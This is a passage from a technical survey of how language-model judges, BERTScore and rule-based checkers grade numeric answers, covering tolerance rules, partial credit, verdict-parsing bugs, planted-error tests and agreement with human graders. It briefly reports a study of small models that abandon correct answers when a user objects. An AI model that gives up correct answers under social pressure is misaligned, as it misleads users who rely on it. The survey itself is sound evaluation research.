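The finance prompt by Ma and colleagues bases the tolerance on the number of decimal places the question requires. The candidate answer must be within 0.005 of the gold answer for two decimals, and within 0.05 for one. If the question doesn't specify rounding, the figures must match exactly after normalisation, with a small allowance if the gold answer has decimals. An answer that misses these limits but is within 1% gets half the points for accuracy.

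Three prompts from other fields show how much these rules can vary. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of hard science problems from OpenAI, accepts a number that matches the gold answer when rounded to one decimal place, as in its example of 6.69 and 6.7. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a difference of 5% on questions about medicines. Ganesan allows an approximate value only if the gold answer is approximate.

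Suppose the question is "How much revenue, in millions of dollars, came from LinkedIn in 2018?" and the gold answer is $5,259 million. The borderline candidate rounds this to $5,300 million. The table also includes a candidate with the last two digits swapped and one that gives the exact amount in a different unit. It lists the verdict that each prompt's wording calls for, though a real judge might not follow that wording.

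| Prompt | $5,300 million (rounded) | $5,295 million (digits swapped) | $5.259 billion (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.70 out of 1 | 0.70 out of 1 | 0.15 out of 1 |
| *FrontierScience* | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| *DrugAudit* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ganesan | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Only the second and fourth prompts give the same three results, and they differ on other answers. The gold value is 5.259 in billions, which rounds to 5.3, so the *FrontierScience* rule could accept "$5.3 billion" and reject "$5,300 million", although they are the same amount. One decimal place is a sensible limit for a number like 6.69, but its strictness depends on the unit.

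The rule in *WorldDB* requires more interpretation. Ganesan gives the example of a gold answer of "about 15 days", for which the judge should accept 14 days. The 5% rule would reject that answer because 14 is nearly 7% below 15. The prompt sets no limit on how far an answer can be from an approximate figure, so one model might accept 12 days and another reject it. Exact gold answers leave much less room for doubt. For example, $65 does not match $185.

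None of the tolerances can separate the rounded figure from the one with swapped digits, because $5,295 million is actually closer to the truth. A simple program could separate them. It would round the gold value to the same precision as the candidate and then require an exact match. Rounded to the nearest hundred, 5,259 becomes 5,300, so the first candidate passes. The second candidate gives four significant digits, and to that precision the gold value is still 5,259, so it fails. (The program would need to know how precise the candidate meant to be, which is not always clear from trailing zeros.)

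### Binary verdicts and partial credit

Most of these judges give a binary verdict, which makes the average easy to interpret. A score of 70% means that the judge accepted 70% of the answers, whereas an average graded score of 0.70 could also mean that every answer was slightly wrong. Graded scores are more useful for long answers, where a binary verdict treats one mistake in ten figures the same as ten mistakes.

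In the earlier example, the gold answer is that operating income rose to $512 million in fiscal 2024, up 8%. A candidate that gives $612 million but has the right year and growth rate would get no point under *LongDS-Bench*, which requires every required field to be correct. *JFinBench* uses one judge for short answers with several blanks, where every blank must match, and another for large answer forms, where the score is the number of matching blanks divided by the total. If the three figures were the blanks on such a form, the candidate would get two thirds despite getting the most important figure wrong.

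The *DrugAudit* judge can answer "Yes", "Partial" or "No", worth 1, ½ and 0. "Partial" applies when the candidate answer gets some of the gold facts right, and "No" applies when it gives a different number from the gold answer. The candidate with $612 million fits both descriptions, so two judges could disagree about it even if both read the figures correctly.

For longer scientific answers, *FrontierScience* uses a list of separate requirements worth 10 points in total, and an answer needs seven points to pass. This shows partial credit and still gives a pass or fail result. It works for numerical answers only if an answer loses more than three points for a wrong main result.

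Ma and colleagues use the most elaborate scheme. For a question with a numerical answer, 60% of the score depends on accuracy, 25% on the unit and scale, 10% on giving one clear answer and 5% on avoiding self-contradiction. A wrong unit also reduces the accuracy points to zero, so the exact amount in billions keeps only the last two parts and gets the 0.15 shown in the table. A wrong number doesn't reduce the unit points. The LinkedIn answer with transposed digits, $5,529 million, therefore loses only the accuracy points and gets 0.40, more than twice the score of the correct amount in billions.

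The scoring of yes-or-no questions is also lenient about figures. The judge gives 55% for the right yes or no, 35% for the supporting facts and 10% for consistency. An answer could correctly say that a company is not capital-intensive, get every supporting ratio wrong and still score 0.65. This may be reasonable if the reader needs only the conclusion. For checking numbers, it would be better to report the score for figures separately, or to fail any answer whose main figure is wrong before awarding points for anything else.

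### Gold answers that say "not disclosed"

A judge can catch a fabricated figure if the gold answer says that the source doesn't give one. For example, the excerpt from Microsoft's filing leaves out the commercial portion of LinkedIn's revenue, so the gold answer to a question about it should be "not disclosed". The judge can then reject the invented $3,140 million without seeing the filing, because any specific amount contradicts the gold answer.

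The prompt needs a rule for questions whose gold answer says that the information is missing. Ma and colleagues include a clear one in a second prompt, for questions about research papers. If the gold answer is "Unanswerable", only a candidate that clearly states that the information is missing is fully correct, and one that offers specific facts gets 0. Ganesan reports that an early version of the *WorldDB* judge, which lacked such a rule, marked "I don't know" as wrong even when the gold answer stated that the information was insufficient. This lowered accuracy on one group of questions by about three percentage points. The prompt also needs to count a refusal as wrong when the gold answer contains a figure.

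Answers that combine a refusal with a guess, such as "not disclosed, but probably around $3 billion", are harder to grade. Under the rule for research papers, this answer should probably get 0 because it includes a specific figure. Ganesan's rule counts a refusal as correct and a fabrication as wrong, and this answer contains both.

A "not disclosed" gold answer is also only as reliable as the search behind it. In *DrugAudit*, the judge approved 91% to 97% of the refusals by the team's own system, DrugClaw, because the gold answer also reported no data. It approved only 1% to 5% of the refusals by competing systems. Wang, Li and colleagues created the gold answers by querying databases through the same kind of retrieval tools that DrugClaw uses, so some of the agreement may be due to the shared tools finding nothing both times, rather than to DrugClaw being better at refusing when it should.

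The method also works only for figures that someone thought to ask about. In the original LinkedIn example, the question is about total revenue, so the gold answer neither supports nor contradicts the added $3,140 million. Ganesan allows "extra accurate context", and the *DrugAudit* prompt allows extra facts if they are correctly stated. Neither judge receives the source, so neither can check the extra facts, and a plausible but invented one is likely to pass.

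The other prompts don't solve this either. One test used in *Mint-Agent* has a separate check for claims that contradict the gold answer, but $3,140 million doesn't contradict anything in it. The finance prompt by Ma and colleagues halves the completeness points when a candidate adds numbers. Completeness is worth 10%, so the invented figure lowers the score by 0.05, to 0.95. Their prompt for research papers requires the judge to penalise any claim that no gold answer supports. That would catch the invented figure, but it would also penalise a true figure that the gold answer leaves out. As long as the judge sees only the gold answer, developers have to choose between letting invented figures through and penalising true ones.

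### Getting the verdict out of the judge's reply

The last step is reading the judge's verdict, and an error there can spoil all the earlier steps. Some judges write out their reasoning before giving the verdict in a fixed form. In *FrontierScience*, the last line must be "VERDICT: CORRECT" or "VERDICT: INCORRECT". Ganesan instead limits the judge to eight tokens, enough for one word, arguing that longer formats create more opportunities for parsing errors.

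The order of the scores can also matter, because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end. In the format that Ma and colleagues prescribe, the overall score comes before the extracted figures and the points for each part, so the model has to give the total before it works these out, unless it has done so beforehand. The model also has to calculate the weighted sum itself. A program could avoid both problems by calculating the sum from the separate scores.

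*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) describes a parsing fault that affected a whole set of results. The study tested whether small language models abandon correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. The judge could reply CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first run, the program counted 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect or unclear.

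According to the grading program, a small model had answered every question correctly before the user objected. Aamir and Bin Adil had read some of the conversations and knew that the model had given wrong answers. They found that the program checked whether the judge's reply contained the letters "CORRECT", which also appear in "INCORRECT", so it counted every rejection as an acceptance. They changed the program to match whole words and look for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the answers, they only had to repeat the grading.

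This fault is easy to introduce, since many judges use the same pair of words. It creates only false acceptances, so a developer who inspects only the rejected answers will never see it. Ganesan avoids the overlap by using "CORRECT" and "WRONG", and his program accepts an answer only if the judge's reply begins with "CORRECT". That is safer for catching wrong figures, though a reply such as "The answer is CORRECT" would cause a false rejection.

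Aamir and Bin Adil recommend checking the distribution of verdicts before trusting any of them. A judge that never rejects an answer is a warning sign. Testing the judge on a few answers with known correct verdicts would be a more direct check, because the distribution can look normal even when some verdicts are wrong.

Developers also have to decide how to count replies that the program can't read. In *DrugAudit*, two judges graded 26,404 answers, and for about 15% of them at least one verdict was unreadable. Wang, Li and colleagues left the unreadable verdicts out of the averages. One version of DrugClaw, which writes longer answers with several claims, had far more of them than the rest, with the main judge's verdict unreadable for 47% of its answers. Its average from that judge was 0.685 without those verdicts. Counting them as wrong would lower it to about 0.36, putting it behind DrugClaw's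 simpler version, which had originally scored slightly lower.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the longer answers were right. Leaving out the cases with unreadable verdicts assumes that they resemble the others, which is doubtful when the answer's length and complexity seem to be the cause. Counting them as wrong penalizes the candidate for a problem in the judge's reply. Where possible, developers should grade those answers again with a simpler format, and report how many verdicts they could not read.

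## Tests with deliberately altered numbers

In the simplest test with planted errors, researchers change one number in a correct text and leave the rest unchanged. If the grader scores the two versions differently, style and length can't be the reason.

How researchers choose the wrong number affects how hard the test is. *FinVerBench* (2026) uses a program to plant exactly one error in each set of company accounts by changing one line by a chosen percentage. The program randomly raises or lowers the figure, because a model could otherwise exploit planted figures always being too high. In one version, it also rounds the new figure to the precision of the accounts. Without rounding, raising LinkedIn's revenue of $5,259 million by 1% would give $5,311.59 million, and the decimals would reveal the error in a table of whole millions.

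A good test also includes harmless changes, such as a paraphrase that keeps the right figure. Without them, a judge that rejected every answer would seem reliable because it would catch every planted error.

### How BERTScore ranks altered figures

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on BERTScore, the embedding score that compares the vectors of individual tokens. They collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from social media posts, financial news and the annual reports of 55 large listed companies. They then altered the numbers in two ways. Random changes moved most amounts and percentages up or down by as much as 100%, with nine altered versions for each number. Rule-based changes followed seven patterns:

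| Rule | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Date shift | Sep. 28, 2025 | Sep. 28, 2029 |
| Duration conversion | 1 week | 7 days, 1 month |
| Extra decimal | 3.5 | 3.56 |
| Fractional shift | 0.25 | 0.37, 0.13 |
| Scale change | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Million to billion | 110 million | 0.11 billion |
| Last-digit edit | 110 | 1,100, 11 |

A language model screened out implausible results, such as a profit margin of 500%. That left 14,651 sets of random changes and 23,730 sets of rule-based ones, each with one sentence, one number and its altered versions.

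Huang and colleagues used three tests. The first takes the altered figures nearest to and farthest from the original, and checks whether BERTScore rates the nearer one as more similar. The second ranks all the altered versions of a sentence by similarity and compares this with their ranking by numerical distance, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

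A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Huang and colleagues use a variant that adjusts for ties. The third test compares changes in two different sentences. If a number changes by 2 in one sentence and by 30 in another, BERTScore should give a higher similarity between the original and altered versions of the first sentence than of the second.

| Test | Result by chance | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
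|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest against farthest, same sentence | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Full ranking, same sentence (tau) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Changes in two different sentences | 50% | 67% | 48% |

BERTScore usually passes the first test, which is the easiest because it uses the two extremes. A set of nine altered versions contains 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.54 means about 28 pairs are in the right order and 8 are not. Across sentences, the result for rule-based changes is no better than chance.

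These figures come from the most common BERT model. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with FinBERT, a version trained further on financial documents, and every result was within two percentage points of the original, or 0.02 for tau. The extra training evidently did little to improve how the model handles the size of numbers.

The 48% is weaker evidence against BERTScore than it looks, because the test measures the distance between two figures by simple subtraction. A share price raised from $5 to $10 changes by 5, while a payment raised from $5,000 to $5,050 changes by 50. To pass, a score would have to rate the first pair as more alike, although the price doubles and the payment rises by 1%. Huang and colleagues also leave units out of their definition of numerical value, which is 15 for both "15%" and "15M". If they applied this definition literally to their conversions, 110 million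 and 0.11 billion would be almost 110 apart, and a score that rated them as equal would lose credit for it.

### Why correct rankings don't provide a pass mark

Developers can't make BERTScore catch wrong figures by choosing the right cut-off, because a cut-off has to work for every question at once. The success rate of 83% to 92% applies only within a sentence.

As the earlier section on formulas showed, a wrong figure lowers the BERTScore of an *N*-token answer by roughly (1 − *s*)/*N*, where *s* is the similarity between the vectors of the right and wrong figures. Suppose that *s* is 0.8 for a figure close to the right one and 0.7 for a figure far from it. These invented similarities give the following scores:

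| Length of the answer | Nearer wrong figure | Farther wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| 30 tokens | 0.993 | 0.990 |

Both rows are in the right order, so BERTScore would pass the first test twice. But a cut-off of 0.96 separates the two short answers and accepts both long ones, while a cut-off of 0.992 separates the long answers and rejects both short ones. Developers could set a different cut-off for each question, but to find it they would need to score altered versions of every gold answer. Comparing the numbers directly would be much easier.

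The ranking tests also compare one wrong figure with another. If income was $512 million, $513 million and $900 million are both wrong unless the tolerance allows $513 million. A grader needs to distinguish wrong figures from right ones, even when the right answer is worded differently, but these tests contain no paraphrases.

In the earlier example, the gold answer is "Revenue increased by 4%". BERTScore gives 0.964 to the same sentence with 3.56% and 0.976 to the one with 40%. Any cut-off low enough to accept 3.56%, which rounds to 4%, also accepts 40%, which is ten times the correct figure. A correct paraphrase would have to score above 0.976 to rank above the 40% answer.

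### Judges with and without a gold answer

A judge that can tell 4% from 40% may still not lower the score when an answer gives the wrong one. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, using a set of 2,400 altered answers called FBI. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 questions and instructions, then told the same model to insert specific kinds of error into the answers. Graduate students reviewed the altered answers and kept an error only if it deserved a lower score. Of the 2,400 alterations, 1,884 were errors in 22 categories and 516 were harmless.

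Six of the categories involve numbers or calculations. Five are errors in answers to reasoning questions, such as mathematical word problems: a wrong calculation, a number miscopied from the question, a wrong final answer after correct working, a wrong unit and a wrong formula. The sixth is a wrong number in a factual answer, such as 1887 instead of 1987.

The table shows how well GPT-4-Turbo did as the judge. In the column without a gold answer, the model gave only a score, and an error counts as missed if the altered answer scored at least as high as the original. With a gold answer, an error counts as missed if the altered answer scored 10 out of 10. The last column counts every altered answer that scored at least 8.

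| Planted error | Number | Missed without gold answer | Full marks with gold answer | At least 8 out of 10 with gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 149 | 28 (19%) | 6 (4%) | 18 (12%) |
| Miscopied number | 83 | 14 (17%) | 4 (5%) | 11 (13%) |
| Final answer only | 97 | 43 (44%) | 1 (1%) | 7 (7%) |
| Unit | 77 | 11 (14%) | 10 (13%) | 24 (31%) |
| Formula | 88 | 15 (17%) | 1 (1%) | 14 (16%) |
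| All reasoning errors | 494 | 111 (22%) | 22 (4%) | 74 (15%) |
| Number in a factual answer | 74 | 52 (70%) | 6 (8%) | 42 (57%) |

The gold answer helped most with wrong final answers. Without it, the judge missed a wrong result at the end of a correct solution in 43 of 97 cases. With it, only one such answer got full marks. Across all factual errors, including wrong names and reversed facts, 11% of answers got full marks when the judge had the gold answer. Without it, the judge left 54% to 76% of the scores unchanged, depending on the prompt.

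The exception is wrong units, which the judge missed about as often with the gold answer as without it. Nearly a third of the answers with wrong units scored 8 or more, so the judge could miss errors such as giving LinkedIn's revenue in billions instead of millions.

The last column also shows that a grader can notice an error without failing the answer. A developer who accepted scores of 8 or higher would have passed more than half of the factual answers with a wrong number. These were mostly long answers, so the grader may have deducted only a little for one wrong date among many correct statements. Asking a yes-or-no question about one specific figure avoids this problem.

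More detailed instructions didn't help GPT-4-Turbo find errors when it had no gold answer. It missed the fewest reasoning errors, 22%, when the prompt asked only for a score. Asking for an explanation raised the share missed to 25%, and adding marking criteria raised it to 33%. Doddapaneni and colleagues report 43% for a prompt that named the quality to assess, but their counts, 186 of 494, give 38%.

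In another version of the test, the judge saw the correct and altered answers side by side and had to choose the better one without being told which was correct. With the simplest prompt, it failed to choose the correct answer for 36% of the reasoning errors. In more than half of these failures, its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The judge did much better when the prompt identified one answer as the reference.

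#### The cost to correct answers

Some of the improvement came from stricter marking in general. When GPT-4-Turbo had the gold answer, it gave full marks to only 63% of the harmless alterations, most of which should have lost nothing. With the simplest prompt and no gold answer, it left the score unchanged for 83% of them. These percentages measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the model marked answers down for some differences in wording once it had a gold answer to compare them with.

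The drawback was much larger for other judges. The table gives the share of answers that got full marks when each judge had the gold answer.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Factual errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4% | 11% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 7% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5% | 1% | 13% |
| Prometheus 2 | 12% | 62% | 38% |

Llama 3 seldom gave full marks to answers with factual errors, but it hardly ever gave full marks to any answer. Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading, gave full marks to answers with factual errors more often than to those with harmless changes. The harmless changes came from several types of question, so the comparison is only approximate. Even so, GPT-4-Turbo was the only one of the four models that usually gave full marks to correct answers and seldom to wrong ones.

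All four models are now well behind the best available, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current judge would perform. A gold answer still helps, though. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, comparing their verdicts with ones computed by fixed rules. The wrong answers were real mistakes by models rather than planted errors. With the gold answer, Claude Opus accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones, while Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, accepted 10.3% and rejected 16.6%. Withholding the gold answers harmed the grading far more than switching between models did.

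### Wrong answers with matching working

Without a gold answer, a judge has to find errors by following the working. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested how well three recent judges do this in mathematics. CoT-Pass@k measures a model's mathematical ability. The model makes *k* attempts at a problem and succeeds if at least one has both the correct final answer and sound reasoning. A program checks the final answer and a judge checks the reasoning.

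The judge's prompt contains the problem and the solution, but no gold answer. Its instructions are to concentrate on the reasoning and look for calculation errors, among other faults. In normal use, the judge receives only solutions whose final answers have passed the program's check. Taşaltı and colleagues also gave it wrong answers, which shows how it performs without that check.

The test started with 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen models to exam and competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four altered copies of each. Every wrong number was off by one or two, had two digits swapped, or had one digit changed. Each judge graded every copy three times, and the table shows how often the judge accepted the solution at least two of the three times.

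| Version of the solution | Final answer | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Right | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | Right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | Right | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | Wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong value wherever the answer appears | Wrong | 25% | 54% | 62% |

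Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge, but the test had limitations. The program changed one number somewhere in the working, and solutions were typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long in four of the five problem sets. The later steps mostly continued from the original number, so a reader might dismiss the change as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected the steps that followed.

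Whether accepting such a solution is a mistake also depends on what the grading is for. If the judge is checking whether a company's net profit was $40 million, it should probably accept a solution with the right profit despite a typing error in the tax line. If a reader will also use the tax figure, accepting that solution is a false acceptance.

The results for wrong final answers are more worrying. R1-distill, the small model chosen as the judge for CoT-Pass@k, accepted 71% of them. The other two models accepted 18% and 34% of the wrong answers when they contradicted the working, but 25% and 54% when the same wrong value appeared throughout.

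At first this seems backwards, since the last version contains more errors. The likely reason is that changing only the final answer leaves a contradiction in the text. If the working arrives at 204 and the last line gives 205, a judge can see the problem without doing any mathematics. Replacing 204 with 205 everywhere removes that clue, and the judge has to redo part of the calculation. (R1-distill went the other way, from 71% to 62%, so this explanation doesn't fit every judge.)

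Near misses were particularly hard to catch in solutions with a consistent wrong value. When that value was within 1% of the right answer, V4-Flash accepted 34% of these solutions, Qwen3.6 71% and R1-distill 69%. When it was more than double the right answer, the rates fell to 9%, 26% and 49%. Swapping the last two digits of LinkedIn's revenue gives $5,295 million, an error of 0.7%, which puts it in the harder group.

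Requiring all three verdicts to be positive would reduce false acceptances. For solutions with a consistent wrong value, V4-Flash's false acceptance rate fell from 25% to 12% and Qwen3.6's from 54% to 28%. But Qwen3.6 also rejected 19% of the unaltered solutions, up from 2%. Neither judge became noticeably better at finding a changed number in the middle of a solution. R1-distill accepted only 36% of the unaltered solutions under this rule, partly because many of its replies ended without a readable verdict.

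A gold answer should make both kinds of wrong final answer equally easy to detect, because 205 differs from a gold answer of 204 whatever the working looks like. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't test this. The closest evidence is the fall from 44% to 1% in Doddapaneni and colleagues' table, for answers with correct working and a wrong result. Developers who have gold answers should therefore always include them in what they show the judge, even if they also want the judge to assess the reasoning.

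### From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors can measure a grader's sensitivity, or how often it reacts to a particular kind of mistake, but not how often a real system makes that mistake. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish errors that arise naturally from those that researchers provoke or construct, and warn that good results on constructed errors don't necessarily transfer to natural ones.

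Part of the problem is the mix of errors. If errors of type *i* make up a share *w*<sub>i</sub> of a system's mistakes, and the judge misses a share *m*<sub>i</sub> of that type, its overall miss rate is

*m* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> × *m*<sub>i</sub>

The judge's overall miss rate of 22% for reasoning errors without a gold answer reflects the mix of errors that Doddapaneni and colleagues planted, in which one in five was a wrong final answer. If a real system gave four wrong final answers for every wrong unit, the same judge would miss 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 14%, or 38%. To estimate the miss rate for their own system, developers need to know how common each type of error is, which they can learn only by examining the system's real mistakes.

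Planted and real errors of the same type may also differ. A program that changes one digit leaves the surrounding text intact, whereas a model that misreads a table may use the wrong figure in its later calculations and explanation. The planted error could be easier for a grader without a gold answer to spot, because it contradicts the rest of the text. It could be harder to spot if it is a near miss, since a real mistake may be far larger.

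In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of financial spreadsheets, using both planted errors and spreadsheets built by AI systems. The judge had a correct spreadsheet for comparison and caught all nine of the planted errors in final calculations, starting values and signs. On the AI-built spreadsheets, it disagreed with experts about the final calculations in 3 of 12 cases, but was right every time about starting values and signs. Such spreadsheets can differ from the reference in layout and method, which makes them harder to compare than a copy with one altered cell.

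These numbers are too small to establish a difference. Even a judge that missed a quarter of errors would have about a 7.5% chance of catching nine in a row. As a rule of thumb, if a judge misses none of *n* planted errors, we can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. A developer who wants to show that a judge misses fewer than 1% of transposed digits needs around 300 examples with no misses.

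Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *RealMath-Eval*, although their comparison doesn't involve planted errors. They gave four judges 224 mathematics solutions by high-school students and 224 by language models imitating students, along with the reference answers and marking schemes. All four judges graded the models' solutions more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave exactly the same score as the experts for 68% of the models' solutions but only 38% of the students'. The higher figure may be closer to the case of financial question-answering systems, since their answers are also machine-written. But the difference shows that a judge's accuracy on one source of mistakes can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

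Developers can reduce this problem by basing the planted errors on mistakes their own system has made. If the system often reads the wrong column of a table, they can replace the right figure with the one from the next column and change every later figure that depends on it. They should test each type of error separately and include correct answers expressed in different words and units to measure false rejections.

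## Comparison with human graders and rule-based checkers

Comparing a judge with people or a rule-based checker shows how the judge handles real model answers. *The Illusion of Progress* compared a judge and ROUGE with three human annotators on 200 answers.

### A judge and ROUGE against three annotators

Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers to questions that people had typed into Google. The annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as wrong. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.80. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt included the gold answer. For ROUGE-L, an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.3. In the table, a "positive" is a wrong answer.

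| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

All six figures match the following counts:

| | Wrong answers (70) | Correct answers (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 3 | 106 |
| Judge rejects | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE accepts | 3 | 30 |
| ROUGE rejects | 67 | 100 |

Each grader accepted only three of the 70 wrong answers, so the judge's advantage came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones, 24 instead of 100. ROUGE caught nearly every wrong answer because it rejected 167 of the 200. For a developer who worries only about wrong answers getting through, this test gives no reason to prefer the judge. (It could not have revealed a small difference anyway. With three misses in 70, the true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.)

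The study's discussion of these results contradicts its table. It describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations, and the judge as having much higher recall. In the table, both have the same recall and ROUGE has poor precision. The discussion and the table probably treat different cases as positive. If correct answers are the positive case, ROUGE has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.23, while the judge has 0.97 and 0.82. These figures fit the description, except that ROUGE still misses only three hallucinations.

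The choice of answers also affects the result. The main text describes a random selection, balanced to include cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, while an appendix suggests that the sample contained only such cases. The appendix can't be right, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is correct, so 200 disagreements would produce 200 correct verdicts in total. The judge was right 173 times and ROUGE 97 times, a total of 270, so both must have been right about at least 70 answers.

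Even so, a sample with many disagreements can make a grader look worse than it is, though the distortion may be small for ROUGE. With no example answers in the prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% of Mistral's answers to the whole question set and ROUGE accepted 7.8%. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least 80% of the answers the judge accepted, close to the 77% of correct answers it rejected in the sample. With five example answers, the judge accepted 35.8% and ROUGE 20.9%, so that minimum falls to 42%. Much of ROUGE's error thus depends on whether the model copies the short format of the gold answers.

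### How the grader changed the ratings of hallucination detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* mainly re-examines hallucination detectors, programs that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong without seeing the gold answer. To rate a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many earlier studies used ROUGE to determine this.

The usual rating for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows four detectors' ratings on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, along with a count of the tokens in each answer.

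| Detector | What it measures | AUROC if ROUGE decides | AUROC if the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | How consistent the model's internal states are across answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | How varied the model's internal states are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
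| Token count | The length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The study gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, the largest it reports for an established detector. That percentage is the fall of 0.268 divided by the new rating, but the drop is 31% when divided by the original rating. A detector that guesses would get 0.5, so it is more useful to measure the drop against perplexity's original lead over guessing. Perplexity lost about three quarters of that lead.

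Semantic entropy also went from the lowest AUROC in the table with ROUGE to the highest with the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the changes were generally smaller and some ratings rose, such as the one for perplexity on trivia questions, which went from 0.733 to 0.789.

Answer length explains much of this. When ROUGE was used to label answers as right or wrong, token count alone predicted the labels better than every detector, because ROUGE-L is biased against long answers. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3. A detector that gives long answers a high risk score will therefore predict ROUGE's labels well, even if it is poor at detecting errors. In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in the model's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on the Google questions had risen from 0.852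 to 0.964.

When the judge graded the answers, greater length was still a weak sign of a wrong answer (AUROC 0.634).

BERTScore did no better than ROUGE. The study treated the judge's verdicts as correct and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama's answers and 0.83 for Mistral's, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore.

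### Agreement with financial experts

The Google questions mostly cover general knowledge, and the results don't separate numeric answers from names and places. Three finance tests are closer to the case of a wrong figure in a report, but none directly counts false acceptances.

*FinLFQA* used GPT-4o to grade long answers that compare two companies. GPT-4o received the financial reports and the gold answer, and scored each candidate answer from one to five on accuracy, numerical correctness and support from the evidence. Two annotators with finance backgrounds rated 50 of the answers on the same scales. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.81 for both accuracy and numerical correctness, and at 0.63 for evidence.

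Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. That share is 65% for numerical correctness but only 40% for evidence, so the judge was much less reliable at deciding whether the reports supported a claim. The sample had only 50 answers, so the true correlation for numerical correctness could plausibly be from 0.68 to 0.89.

*Fin-RATE* used 4,500 questions about company filings, divided equally into three types. Three judges labelled the answers as correct, partial, incorrect or failed. The table shows how often each judge, and a panel combining all three, agreed with human graders.

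| Judge | Details in one document | Comparing companies | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Weighted panel | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The panel converts the labels into numbers (5 for correct, 3 for partial, 1 for incorrect and 0 for failed) and takes a weighted average. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and kept the one that gave the best agreement with the human graders. If they measured the final agreement on the same answers, it will be too high, but probably only slightly, because there are only three weights and 1,500 answers of each type.

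The weights matter more for wrong figures, because the panel offers little protection when its most heavily weighted judge accepts one. GPT-5 has 74% of the weight on questions about several companies or years. If it gives a wrong figure a 5 and the other two judges give it a 1, the average is 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 1 = 3.96, which rounds to 4, and the panel treats 4 as correct. On questions about one document, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 70% of the weight and can outweigh the other two in the same way.

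Even a panel that weights its judges equally may provide fewer independent opinions than it has judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, cites a test by Kohli in which nine leading judges made so many of the same mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BizFinBench*, found weaker agreement on financial tasks in Chinese. They compared four judges with experts who had rated answers by Qwen2.5-7B. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two graders rank the answers. The correlation was 0.70 to 0.80 when Qwen2.5-7B had to choose software tools and their settings, but only 0.31 to 0.48 when it had to describe financial data, a task that depends on stating figures and trends correctly.

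In a more elaborate method, a model first rewrites the answer to improve one quality at a time, and the judge then compares the original with the improved version. This raised the correlation for every judge on both tasks, but the best result for describing data was only 0.57.

The higher figures, for choosing tools, may come from very few cases. Without ties, Spearman's correlation for *n* items is

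ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

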